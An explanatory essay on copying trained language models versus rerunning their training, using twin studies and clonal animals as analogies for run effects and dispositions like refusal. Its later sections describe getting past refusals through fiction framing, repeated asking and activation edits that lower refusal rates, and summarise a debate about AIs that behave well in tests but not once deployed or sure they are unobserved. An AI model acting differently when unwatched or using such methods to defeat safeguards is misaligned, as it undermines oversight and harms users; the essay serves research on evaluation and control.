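# Copying a trained network versus rerunning the training that produced it

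## Copies, reruns and twins: the terms of the comparison

Researchers who want to know why an AI model behaves as it does often need a second model to compare it with. They can copy the finished model, which takes about as long as copying any large file and produces an exact duplicate. Or they can run the training again, which costs roughly as much as the first time and produces a new model that nobody knows beforehand how closely will resemble the original. People often compare both kinds of pair to identical twins, but the comparison fits copies badly because twins separate early in development, whereas a copy is made after training is finished.

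Identical twins come from a single fertilised egg, so they start with the same genome, but they then develop separately, each with their own illnesses, accidents and friends. When they turn out alike in some trait, the likeness is evidence about what they had in common early on, which is why the twin method can estimate the influence of genes by comparing identical pairs with fraternal ones. Copies of a trained model are made after training ends, so they share their entire training history and have identical weights. If two copies both refuse to write a computer virus, they agree because their weights are the same. Their agreement cannot show which part of training caused the refusal, because nothing in training differed between them.

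### The vocabulary of training

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each word (or piece of a word) that might come next. Its weights are the numbers inside that function. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a weight as the strength of one connection between two of the network's nodes, and a large model has billions of them. Together the weights determine how the network responds to any input, so anyone with the weights and the code to run them has the model.

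The weights start out random, and training improves them in small steps. At each step the network predicts every next word in a batch of text, and an algorithm called the optimiser shifts each weight slightly in a direction that should improve those predictions. The models in Pythia, a public family built for research, were trained for 143,000 steps with 1,024 passages of text in each batch (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, *PolyPythias*, 2025).

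A recipe is everything the developer chooses for training: the network's architecture, the data, the optimiser, and the schedule that sets (among other things) the step size at each point. A run is one execution of a recipe from start to finish. A recipe leaves some things to chance, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data. A computer draws both from a random number generator, which always produces the same output when it starts from the same number, called the seed.

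What a new seed changes depends on the training software. The program that trained Pythia shuffles whole documents before cutting them into passages of equal length, so a different seed produces different passages as well as a different order. For that reason, van der Wal and colleagues prefer the term "batch composition". A researcher can also use separate seeds for the starting weights and the data, as in the experiments of *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), and so change either one while keeping the other fixed.

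A checkpoint is a snapshot of the weights saved at some point in training. Each Pythia run has 154 of them: one before the first step, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every thousand steps after that. A checkpoint is enough to resume training when combined with the optimiser's internal state and the current place in the data.

Developers of chat assistants train in stages. Pretraining, the long first stage, uses a huge text corpus to produce a base model that has absorbed a great deal about language and the world but mostly continues whatever text it is given. Post-training, which is shorter, turns the base model into an assistant through further training on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for outputs that people or automatic checks approve. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which documents a model family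 with published data, code and checkpoints, reports about 47 days for the pretraining side of its 32-billion-weight model and about 9 for post-training. Each stage has its own recipe, so an assistant's recipe is a series of recipes, each starting from the weights that the previous stage produced.

### An assistant with an odd line

A disposition is a lasting tendency of a model to behave a certain way in certain situations. For example, an assistant might refuse to write an email that impersonates a bank to collect passwords, but write the same email when the user wants it as a prop in a short story, even though it would work on a real customer. If the assistant still does this a week later, and for most phrasings of the two requests, this pattern is a disposition.

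Post-training is the obvious candidate for the source of the line, since developers often train refusal there on purpose. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) includes a category for safety-targeted training, with refusal as a primary target of the optimisation. Perhaps the examples in that stage included many blunt requests for scams and hardly any framed as fiction. But the base model may already have had this tendency, because its corpus was full of crime novels containing such emails. The line could also be due to chance rather than any choice by the developer, if a few borderline examples came up late in the last stage and another shuffle would have put the line somewhere else. All of these explanations fit the finished assistant equally well.

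### Training as a map

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, write training as a function that takes the weights at one step, together with a sample of randomness, and returns the weights at a later step. With the data as a separate input, a whole run of $T$ steps becomes

$$W_T = F(W_0, D, u)$$

Here $W_0$ is the starting weights, $D$ the data, $u$ the noise of training (chiefly the data order), and $W_T$ the final weights. $F$ is the rest of the recipe (architecture, optimiser and schedule). The seed determines $W_0$ and the planned part of $u$. The unplanned part arises because chips working in parallel can add the same numbers in a different order from run to run, which changes the rounding errors.

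The choice of inputs to $F$ depends on what one means to vary. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) treats training as a function of the starting weights alone and leaves everything else inside the function. Here the data are a separate input because they are the part of the training recipe that people most often suspect.

One can also cut the map at any step $k$:

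$$W_k = F^{0\to k}(W_0, D_1, u_1), \qquad W_T = F^{k\to T}(W_k, D_2, u_2)$$

where $D_1$ and $u_1$ are the data and noise before the cut, and $D_2$ and $u_2$ those after it. Leaving aside the optimiser's internal state, whatever happened before step $k$ can affect the finished model only through $W_k$. The boundary between pretraining and post-training is a natural place to cut. If the crime novels in the corpus have anything to do with the assistant's line, their influence must already be present in some form in the weights of the base model.

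Real pipelines are more complicated than two equations. Ettinger and colleagues ran one intermediate stage as two parallel runs and merged the resulting models, and ran each post-training stage several times with different settings. When a developer picks the best of several attempts, that selection is also part of the model's history. If the developer picks partly on refusal scores, some of the model's tendency to refuse comes from the selection.

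The map outputs the final weights $W_T$. Given a prompt $x$, the model samples an answer $y$ from a distribution $p(y \mid x, W_T)$, which depends on $W_0$, $D$ and $u$ only through $W_T$. If two entirely different histories ended in the same final weights, the two models would have the same distribution of answers to every prompt.

### Five operations

Copying duplicates the output of $F$ without evaluating $F$ again. A replay, or same-seed rerun, evaluates $F$ a second time on the same inputs. To branch, a researcher copies the network at step $k$ and continues training the copy separately. This evaluates only $F^{k\to T}$, usually several times from one $W_k$. Frankle and colleagues do this when they duplicate a network at step $k$ and train the duplicates with different noise. An independent rerun keeps $F$ and $D$ but draws a new $W_0$ and $u$. In the last operation, the researcher changes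 $F$ or $D$, ideally in only one respect.

| Operation | Shared | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the finished weights | The whole history and the final weights | The prompts, and the element of chance in each answer |
| Replaying a run from its seed | Recipe, starting weights, data order | Nothing by design; rounding errors in the hardware |
| Branching from a checkpoint | Everything up to step $k$ | Data order, data or settings after step $k$ |
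| Rerunning with a new seed | Recipe, including the data | Starting weights and data order |
| Rerunning with the recipe changed | Every part of the recipe except one | The changed part, and the seed if the researcher draws a new one |

Human twins do not match any of these rows exactly. A branch from a very early checkpoint is the closest in timing, because it shares a start with the other copy and then develops separately. But a network's starting weights are random numbers and hold nothing comparable to a genome. Any counterpart to the genome is in the training recipe, and two independent reruns share all of that, including the entire corpus, though they see it in a different order. Human twins never share so much of their environment, so a difference between two independent reruns is a much purer measure of chance than a difference between twins.

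### Showing that a disposition exists, and showing where it came from

We need separate evidence to establish whether the assistant really has a disposition to refuse the plain request and grant the fictional one, and what in its training gave it that disposition.

Copies are well suited to the question of existence. Because the weights are the same in every trial, any difference between answers must come from the prompt, the surrounding setup or the sampling, and the experimenter controls the first two. (How many trials are needed, and what they are a sample of, are separate statistical questions that are easy to get wrong.) A rerun is a poor substitute here, because a second model trained from a new seed might refuse both requests while the released model still writes the email.

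Reruns are better than copies for finding what caused a behaviour, because this requires comparing cases that differ in the suspected cause, and a thousand copies all share one training history. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a model as an artifact, the particular object that one run produced, from the procedure that made it. Tests on copies can measure the artifact's behaviour to any precision, but they cannot show whether the procedure would produce the same behaviour again.

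Finished weights contain some evidence of how they were trained. A model that reproduces a page word for word, for example, was almost certainly trained on that page. But interpreting this evidence requires some knowledge of what training generally does, and that knowledge has to come from other training runs.

The question of origin also has two readings. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of data attribution, which tries to identify the training examples responsible for a behaviour. Some methods estimate each example's effect on the one model that the actual run produced, while others consider what would happen if the data were reshuffled and a model trained afresh. The literature often mixes the two up. For the assistant, one might ask whether this very model would still write the email if the crime novels had been missing from its corpus.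 Testing that means replaying the run without the novels and with as much else as possible unchanged. This is harder than it sounds, since with software like Pythia's a missing document can shift the boundaries of every passage after it. Or one might ask whether crime novels in the corpus tend to produce assistants that write this line, which means comparing a set of runs with the novels and a set without, over many seeds. The two answers could well differ, because the novels might matter a great deal in one run and very little on average.

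How far they disagree depends on the size of the run effect, the part of a model's behaviour that comes from its particular run and not from its recipe. Where run effects are large, training is strongly path-dependent, meaning that its outcome depends heavily on the details of the run. Suppose a developer retrains once without the novels and the line disappears. Removing the novels may not be the cause, because a new seed alone might have removed the line. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) contains a good analogy for this: before claiming that two objects differ in length, one measures the same object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. In the same way, independent reruns of the unchanged recipe show how much models vary from run to run.

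Reruns are also expensive and often unavailable to outside researchers. The 56 days of training described in *Olmo 3* used a cluster of 1,024 chips. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, for a model far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Researchers outside the companies that train these models can usually query a model and sometimes download its weights. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, complains in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that even companies that allow some access to a model's internals rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and that researchers get even fewer chances to examine more than one run of a large model.

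## What twins and cloned animals show about development

People who study human development have relied on identical twins because nobody can raise the same child twice. If a pair of twins differ, the genes they inherited cannot be the reason.

### The classical twin design

If two identical twins both love taking risks, that is only weak evidence that their genes are the cause, because they share their parents and home as well as their genome. The classical twin design therefore compares identical twins with fraternal twins, who grow from two separate eggs and share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. Fraternal twins also normally grow up in one household at the same time, so if identical pairs are more alike than fraternal pairs, the extra likeness should come from their greater genetic similarity.

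Researchers measure likeness as a correlation across many pairs. A correlation of 1 means that twins always have matching scores, and 0 means that they are no more alike than strangers. The researchers then divide the variance of the trait (how widely people's scores spread) into three shares that add up to 1. The genetic share, or heritability, is $h^2$. The shared-environment share, $c^2$, covers whatever makes two children in one home alike apart from their genes, and the residual share, $e^2$, takes everything left over. Identical (monozygotic, MZ) twins have both $h^2$ and $c^2$ in common, while fraternal (dizygotic, DZ) twins have half of $h^2$ and all of $c^2$:

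$$r_{MZ} = h^2 + c^2, \qquad r_{DZ} = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + c^2$$

Solving these for the three shares gives the formulas of the Scottish geneticist Douglas Falconer:

$$h^2 = 2(r_{MZ} - r_{DZ}), \qquad c^2 = 2r_{DZ} - r_{MZ}, \qquad e^2 = 1 - r_{MZ}$$

Suppose a questionnaire on risk-taking gives a correlation of 0.60 for identical pairs and 0.35 for fraternal pairs. Doubling the difference of 0.25 gives a heritability of 0.50. The shared environment accounts for 2 × 0.35 − 0.60 = 0.10, and the residual is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

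These shares describe differences between people. A heritability of 0.50 means half of the variance among the people tested is associated with genetic differences among them. Heritability would be zero in a population of clones, even though every clone would need its genes as much as anyone else does.

The residual is harder to interpret than the other two. According to *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences*, it includes mutations that arise after conception, random changes in the chemical marks that regulate genes (epigenetic changes), other random processes, and measurement error, as well as differences in environment such as separate friends and illnesses. Twin researchers usually call it the "non-shared environment", which suggests only the last of these.

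### Equal environments and other objections

The twin design depends on the equal-environments assumption, which holds that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than those of fraternal twins, at least in ways that affect the trait. Critics doubt this, since parents often dress identical twins alike and identical twins tend to spend more time together. *The genetic basis of music ability*, a review of research on musical talent, lists it among the assumptions that critics dispute. Music is a good test case because two identical sisters may well be more likely than two fraternal sisters to end up in the same violin class.

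A small violation of the equal-environments assumption has a large effect on the estimates. If 0.05 of the identical twins' correlation of 0.60 comes from more similar treatment, the true heritability is 0.40, but Falconer's formula gives 0.50, an error twice the size of the violation. The formula also gives 0.10 for shared environment, when the true value is 0.15.

Defenders have tested the assumption on families who were wrong about whether their twins were identical or fraternal and raised them accordingly. If treatment produced the extra likeness between identical twins, the likeness should depend on what the parents believe. These studies have mostly found that it depends on the true genetic relationship. Defenders also argue that parents treat identical twins alike partly because the twins behave alike. That seems right to some extent, but it broadens heritability to include effects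 that depend on how other people react. Neither reply addresses the womb, where most identical pairs share a placenta and fraternal pairs almost never do. Sharing a placenta can also make twins less alike, if one of them gets more of the blood supply.

Other violations push the estimates in the opposite direction. People tend to have children with partners who resemble them, which makes fraternal twins genetically more alike than the formulas assume, so the heritability estimate comes out too low. The formulas also treat genetic effects as adding up. When a trait depends on particular combinations of genes, fraternal twins can be less than half as alike as identical twins, and the formula for $c^2$ then gives a negative number. If a gene matters only in some homes, such as one that affects piano talent only in homes with a piano, the classical design counts the combined effect of gene and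 home as genetic.

### Adoption and twins raised apart

Adoption separates shared genes from a shared home, so adoption studies can estimate some of the shares directly. In principle, unrelated children raised in the same adoptive family have only their environment in common, and identical twins raised by different families have only their genes. The model above predicts a separate correlation for each kind of pair.

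| Pair | Predicted correlation | In the risk-taking example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical twins raised together | $h^2 + c^2$ | 0.60 |
| Fraternal twins raised together | $\tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + c^2$ | 0.35 |
| Identical twins raised apart | $h^2$ | 0.50 |
| Adoptive siblings raised together | $c^2$ | 0.10 |

*What makes each of us unique?* (Leao, Duque and Dietrich, 2024) summarises findings that adoptive siblings resemble each other no more than children from different households do, and that identical twins raised apart are strikingly similar to those raised together. Both findings suggest that growing up in the same home does little to make people alike. The twin finding also bears on the equal-environments dispute, because being dressed the same by their parents cannot explain the likeness of twins raised in separate homes.

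These studies also have weaknesses, because separated identical twins are rare, some pairs met before they were tested, and adoption agencies tend to choose similar kinds of family. Even twins separated at birth have already shared about nine months of development. The correlation between twins raised apart therefore reflects both their genome and everything they shared before separation, which makes it the closest human counterpart to branching a training run from a checkpoint.

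### Fifty years of twin studies

Polderman and colleagues (2015) pooled fifty years of twin research, covering nearly 18,000 traits from 2,748 publications, according to *Missing compared to what?*. The publications included 14,558,903 twin pairs, although many pairs took part in several studies and so count more than once. Averaged over all traits, heritability was 0.49 and the shared environment 0.17, which leaves 0.34 for the residual. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* reports that a 1978 review of 30 twin studies of intelligence had already found a similar heritability of 46%.

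The averages are less certain than the number of pairs suggests. Polderman and colleagues estimated the shares in two ways, once from the twin correlations and once from the ACE model, a statistical model that fits the same three shares to the data. For cognitive traits, the correlations gave 0.55 for genes and 0.10 for the shared environment, while the model gave 0.47 and 0.18. The model therefore attributed 0.08 less of the variance to genes and 0.08 more to the shared environment. This is probably partly because researchers usually fit the model so that no share can fall below zero, whereas Falconer's formulas can give negative estimates, which affect the average over many studies.

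Either way, about a third of the variance is due to neither genes nor home. Researchers cannot tell from human data how much of that third comes from having different teachers, having a bad day at the test, or chance in how a body and brain grow. Finding out requires genetically identical individuals whose surroundings an experimenter controls.

### Animals with one genome

Biologists use the term developmental noise for differences between organisms that neither genes nor measured environment explain. Klaus Gärtner (1990) did much of the early work on it with inbred mice, which are genetically almost identical after many generations of mating between close relatives. Over some twenty years he tried to make laboratory animals uniform by standardising both their genes and their housing. *Reduced levels of two modifiers of epigenetic gene silencing, Dnmt3a and Trim28* reports that the animals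 still varied about as much as before, and that moving them into the wild did not increase the variation. He attributed 20 to 30% of the range in body weight to the environment after birth and called the remaining 70 to 80%, which had no known origin, "the third component". Leao and colleagues describe how he also split eight-cell embryos in half and implanted the halves in different surrogate mothers. The unexplained share of the variance in body weight was again 70 to 80%.

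Gärtner's 70 to 80% and the human residual of about a third are shares of different totals, so comparing them doesn't show that mice are noisier than people. Human variance includes large genetic differences, and inbred mice have almost none, so the same amount of noise makes up a larger share of the smaller total variance in mice.

Marbled crayfish are all female and reproduce without mating, so every brood is a set of clones. Vogt, Huber and colleagues (2008), in *Production of different phenotypes from the same genotype in the same environment*, studied clone-mates raised in the same environment and found that a single genotype could still lead to many different outcomes, with variation arising at every stage of life. They suggest that chemical patterning in the early embryo is probably the first source of this variation, and that self-reinforcing loops between behaviour and metabolism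 take over later.

Freund and colleagues (2013) looked for loops of this kind in mice, in a report that Science in the Classroom reproduces with annotations as *New neurons stand out from the crowd*. They kept 40 inbred females together for three months in one large enclosure with several levels, nesting boxes and connecting tubes. Twenty antennas tracked a transponder in each mouse. They calculated each mouse's "roaming entropy", which is high when a mouse spreads its time evenly over the whole enclosure and low when it keeps to a few spots. The variance between mice in cumulative roaming entropy grew 22-fold from the first of four successive periods to the last.

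Part of that growth arises because the scores are cumulative. If every mouse had kept its first-period habits, adding up four equal periods would have multiplied the variance by 16. But a mouse's first-period score did not significantly predict how fast its total rose afterwards, so fixed habits do not explain all of the growth. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* avoids this effect of adding up periods by scoring each three-week block separately, in a later group of 38 mice. The differences between individuals again increased over 12 weeks.

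In the 2013 group, the mice that roamed more widely also grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The correlation was 0.46, which means the two measures shared about a fifth of their variance. The mice could still differ in their experience in the womb, their litter, a handful of new mutations, and most of all their interactions with the 39 others.

### Clonal fish, alone from birth

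The Amazon molly, a small freshwater fish, allows much tighter control. The species is all female, and its young are clones of their mother. Newborns need no parental care, so an experimenter can isolate them on the day they are born. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, used mothers that were sisters from one brood. In the strictest condition, each young fish lived alone for seven weeks in a quarter of a tank, behind a sponge that let water through but blocked sight and touch. Tank temperatures never differed by more than one degree.

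The researchers then put each fish in an open arena on four occasions and measured how far it swam in five minutes. About 30% of the variation came from consistent differences between individuals, a share biologists call the repeatability. The rest came from the same fish behaving differently from one trial to the next. Siblings that had lived together for their first 7 or 28 days differed from each other as much as the others did. Bierbach and colleagues also note that the clones varied about as much as fish of a related, sexually reproducing species measured in a similar way, so removing the genetic differences had not made the fish noticeably more uniform.

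In *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) investigated when these differences begin. They photographed 26 isolated clones every three seconds, eleven hours a day, for 70 days. The repeatability of swimming speed was already 0.65 on the first day of life. This figure is not directly comparable with the 30% from the earlier study, because hourly averages within one day will naturally agree better than short trials two days apart. Speed in the first week predicted speed in the tenth, and the differences between fish widened gradually over the whole period. Laskowski and colleagues conclude that much of this individuality originates before birth, though they cannot rule out that differences arose in the few hours between birth and the move to the tanks.

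With only eight mothers, they found no sign that a fish's mother made any difference to its speed. A larger experiment did find a difference. In *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) tracked 107 clones of 13 mothers for four weeks, some of them in water with a predator's scent. The scent made the fish slower and kept them closer to shelter, but it did not change how much they differed from one another. The mother's identity explained 66% of the variance in swimming speed (with a wide margin of error, from 37 to 89%), and consistent differences among individuals beyond that explained only 6%. For time spent near the shelter, the mother's identity explained 2% of the variance and individual differences explained 27%.

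All the mothers were clones too, and their own behaviour did not predict that of their young. They may have passed on different amounts of hormones or nutrients, or different epigenetic marks. Gallagher and colleagues think one likely reason their repeatability for speed was lower than in the 2022 study is that they had more fish and more mothers. If so, some of what looked like individuality in the smaller study came from differences between mothers, and what counts as developmental noise depends partly on what the experimenters recorded and how many families they had.

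Some of the variation between genetically identical animals seems to be chance in the strict sense. In the fruit fly's visual system, certain neurons connect to one of two target regions, partly at random. Leao and colleagues describe experiments in which the imbalance between the left and right sides of this wiring determined how well a fly turned towards an object. Each fly's performance was stable over time, but the offspring of the best and worst performers covered the whole range again. An accident of development can therefore produce a lasting disposition that offspring don't inherit. The run effect in a trained network, if it is large, would be similar.

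### Looking for the genome in a network

Applying these findings to AI models requires deciding which part of training corresponds to the genome. A genome is present before development starts and keeps acting throughout life. Differences between genomes also lead to consistent differences between organisms, which is why relatives resemble each other.

Like a genome, the starting weights are present from the beginning, and an experimenter can give two runs the same ones. But selection has not shaped them, and training overwrites them, whereas a fish's cells still read the same genes in its tenth week. The starting weights might still influence where a run ends up, much as a chance event in an early embryo might affect the adult animal, and that would make them a source of developmental noise.

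The seed is a worse candidate. Nearby seeds produce unrelated random numbers, so similar seeds don't make two models relatives. The seed also usually fixes the data order, so it mixes what a network has at the start with what happens to it later.

The architecture is a better match for the genome in some respects. It stays the same throughout training, and developers select architectures by keeping those that work. However, many models share nearly the same architecture and behave very differently because their data differ. Like the body plan of a species, the architecture limits what can develop but does not explain the differences between individuals.

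The remaining candidate for a network's genome is the whole training recipe. Developers pass recipes on with small changes, and models from one recipe should resemble each other more than models from different recipes. But the recipe includes the data, which are the network's experience, so it corresponds to both a genome and an upbringing. In that respect, independent reruns are more like Amazon mollies with the same genome raised in matching tanks than like human twins. The run effect then corresponds to developmental noise, but a researcher knows what differs between two reruns, which is impossible with two fish, and can hold the starting weights or the data order fixed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) applies this logic to refusal, since separating the effect of a pretraining run from that of its data recipe takes two runs of the same recipe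 with the same post-training.

Networks have no clear equivalent of fraternal twins. Falconer's formulas for estimating heritability need pairs that share half of the genetic influence and all of the shared environment, and sexual reproduction produces such pairs by shuffling genes. Two networks could share half of their starting weights or half of their training documents, but that wouldn't guarantee that they share half of the influence on a trait.

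### Putting copies into the twin formulas

Suppose someone applies the formulas to copies anyway. They take a hundred different assistants, make two copies of each, and measure how often each copy refuses a fixed set of borderline requests. If they measure exactly, the two copies of each assistant have the same refusal rate, so the correlation across the hundred pairs is 1 and the residual $e^2$ is 0. It would also be 0 for any other trait, such as how often the assistants use semicolons.

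Estimating the other two shares requires a stand-in for fraternal twins. If independent reruns fill that role and correlate at 0.80, the formulas give a heritability of 0.40 and a shared environment of 0.60. If unrelated models with a correlation of 0 are used instead, heritability comes out at 2 and the shared environment at −1, which are impossible values for shares of variance. The correlation between copies is 1 in both calculations, so the results differ only because of the other pairs. The reruns do provide some information, because 1 − 0.80 = 0.20 is the share of the variance that comes from the run rather than the recipe. But Falconer's formula doubles this figure to correct for fraternal twins sharing half their genes, which has no equivalent in reruns.

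If an assistant writes a scam email as a prop for a story, its copies would do the same whatever had caused the tendency, so their agreement is not evidence about the cause. The correlation between identical twins is informative only because it could have had almost any value.

In practice the correlation between copies will be slightly below 1, because assistants choose their words partly at random and may refuse a request one time and grant it the next. With only a few answers from each copy, the correlation might be 0.90, and the formula would give a residual of 0.10. In a human study that residual would combine measurement error with real differences between the twins, but between copies it is all measurement error. With ten times as many answers from each copy, the correlation would rise to about 0.99.

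## What experiments on copies of one model can show

An experimenter can ask a language model the same question a hundred times, using a fresh copy each time that has not seen the other trials. A human volunteer would soon start repeating earlier answers, so the results would mostly reflect memory and patience. Fresh copies let the experimenter measure a disposition far more exactly than is possible in people or animals.

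### Restoring the subject after each experiment

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose cite this advantage in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", which argues for optimism and puts the risk of human extinction from future AI at about 1%. They argue that research on controlling AIs is easier than research on controlling people because researchers can try many interventions on a model, run it in simulated environments with and without each one, and reset its "memories" every time. They say this makes the experiments "perfectly reproducible" and keeps the AI from adapting to what the experimenters do, whereas psychologists cannot keep their subjects from adapting.

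A language model's weights stay fixed while it answers, so its only memory of a conversation is the text, and deleting the text returns the model to its earlier state. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) describes this as an advantage of simulating people with a model, since the same simulated person can go through many experiments without one affecting the next. If an assistant keeps notes between conversations, the experimenter also has to restore the notes to their earlier state.

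"Perfectly" is too strong, though, because a model in the same state does not always give the same answer. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 prompts to each model five times, with the deliberate randomness in its word choice switched off. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave the same answer, character for character, all five times for 73.4% of the prompts. Qwen 2.5 7B, a similar model from Alibaba, did so for 17.6%. Larsen suspects the cause is rounding errors in chips that process many requests at once, much like the errors that make a training run hard to repeat exactly.

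Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, objects that the argument covers only AI that resembles current language models. He expects the most powerful future systems to work more like brains and to keep learning as they act. The weights of such a system would change with every experience, so in his example, reading the morning newspaper is enough to put all earlier experimental results in doubt. Belrose replied that experimenters could let the AI learn for a while in different environments and see what happens.

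Belrose's suggestion seems workable, but it changes what the experiment measures. Once copies learn separately, they are no longer identical, so ten of them would show ten ways the system might develop. The system in use would develop in an eleventh way, because it would have experiences that none of the copies had.

Sam Marks, commenting on Byrnes's post, agrees with Pope and Belrose that researchers can more easily find out which alignment techniques work on AIs than which work on people. He worries about AIs much smarter than any human that behave well in the laboratory and then go out into the world, where people would struggle to monitor many of their interactions. Mikhail Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, adds that nobody knows how to observe what such an AI would do once it can verify that it is not in a simulation. Both objections concern inputs rather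 than copying. The copies in the laboratory and in the world would have identical weights but receive different inputs, and identical weights guarantee the same tendencies only for the same input.

### Asking one prompt many times

The simplest copy experiment is to repeat one prompt. The software picks each word of an answer at random, according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0 the software always takes the likeliest word, and at 1 it follows the model's probabilities as they stand. If an experimenter puts the same prompt to $n$ fresh copies and $k$ of them misbehave, the estimated rate and its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) are

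$$\hat p = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

If 20 of 1,000 copies write the scam email, the estimated rate is 2%, with a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. If none do, the true rate is very probably below 0.3%, since the upper limit of a 95% interval is about $3/n$ when nothing happens in $n$ trials. Asking many copies can therefore reveal a tendency that a single question would almost certainly miss, and it can set an upper limit on the rate of one that never appears.

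The estimate is valid for this model with this prompt at this temperature. A researcher who uses the model over the internet must also trust that it does not change during the experiment. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on using language models in psychology, lists hidden updates between rounds of data collection among the threats to such experiments. Researchers can remove that risk by downloading the weights.

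### Refusals that change from one answer to the next

Larsen measured how consistently models refuse by giving them the same prompts repeatedly. The 876 prompts were plain harmful requests from two standard test sets, without any tricks to get around safety training. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B each answered every prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1, for a total of 70,080 answers. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Larsen counted a prompt as a flip if a model's 20 answers to it did not all receive the same label.

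On average, 24.9% of prompts flipped, ranging from 18.4% for Gemma to 27.7% for Qwen 3. Some of this comes from mixing temperatures, which few users would do. With the temperature fixed, five answers to the same prompt disagreed in 7.8% of cases at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

The labels also account for some of the flips. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%, and when he counted it as compliance, it fell to 17.8%. The judge also labelled identical answers differently, which caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0. A second judge labelled the answers of two of the models, and when Larsen kept only the answers on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for those models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. He cautions that this filter may also remove genuinely borderline answers.

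A flip rate also depends on how many answers are sampled per prompt. If a model grants a request 2% of the time, the chance of a flip is 10% in five answers and 33% in twenty. More answers can turn a consistent prompt into a flip but never the reverse, so flip rates are not comparable between tests that sample different numbers of answers per prompt. The underlying compliance rate does not depend on the number of answers.

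The models can flip like this and still have a disposition to refuse. An assistant that refuses a request 18 times in 20 may have a stable tendency to refuse it 90% of the time. Answers are more consistent for some kinds of request than for others. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword and found that 89% of the 112 copyright requests had fewer than 16 of their 20 answers in agreement, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests.

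Testers get a more reliable result by asking more than once. One answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of its 20 answers for 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of ten answers matched for 97.8%. Both figures are slightly too high because the answers compared were among the 20 that determined the majority. Someone who wants a harmful answer can also ask again. Among the 454 combinations of model and prompt with at least one compliant answer, the median expected number of attempts before the first one was two, although that includes requests the models usually granted.

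The "random seeds" in Larsen's subtitle fix the choice of words in an answer and have nothing to do with training.

### Two prompts that differ in one feature

An experimenter can find out what triggers a behaviour by giving two groups of copies prompts that differ in only one respect. For the assistant with the odd line, one group might get the request for an email impersonating a bank, and the other the same request with an added sentence explaining that the email is a prop for a short story. If 95 of 100 copies refuse the first and 10 of 100 refuse the second, the difference is 85 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4. This wouldn't work with one person, who would remember the first version when reading the second, but copies can receive both versions in the same starting state.

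The result shows that the added sentence causes this model to grant the request, but it is less clear which aspect of the sentence does so. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes how changing one variable in a prompt can lead a model to infer that related background facts have also changed. The sentence about a story may suggest a harmless hobbyist, a longer conversation or an adult user, and the model might be responding to any of these. The experimenter can separate them with further pairs. One pair might add an equally long but irrelevant sentence, and another might keep the fiction but have the user mention a real customer.

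The result may also not hold for other wordings of the prompt. Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1973, when Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". In a thought experiment he borrowed, a researcher tests whether people perform some task better with nouns than with verbs, using many people but only one small set of words. However many people take part, the result may be due to those particular words. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies the idea to claims about what language models can do. It warns that intuitions about which changes of wording matter can be badly wrong, because a change that makes no difference to people may still affect a model.

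The remedy is to write many versions of the pair and calculate a standard error that allows for correlation between answers to the same version. Asking one wording thousands of times does not help. Suppose an experimenter collects 50 answers to each of 20 versions, and answers to the same version have a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 answers then carry about as much information as 39 independent ones, and the true standard error is about five times the one from the simple formula. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that on popular tests, standard errors that allow for related questions can be more than three times as large as those from the simple formula.

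### Changing the model's internal state

Pope and Belrose describe testing "with and without the cognitive intervention," which is hardly possible with a human brain. As a network processes text, each layer produces intermediate numbers, called activations, that feed into the next layer. The activations differ for every prompt, while the weights stay the same. An experimenter who has the weights can stop the computation partway, change some activations and let it continue. An untouched copy given the same prompt serves as the control, so the edit is the only planned difference between the two runs.

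In one version, the experimenter records the activations on many requests that the assistant refuses and many that it grants, then subtracts the average for the granted requests from the average for the refused ones. If this part of the assistant's internal state is needed for refusal, subtracting that difference from the activations should make the assistant refuse less often. In another version, the experimenter records activations while one copy reads the plain request for the scam email and inserts them into a second copy that is reading the short-story version. If the second copy refuses, the inserted activations contain enough of the difference between the two requests to change the outcome.

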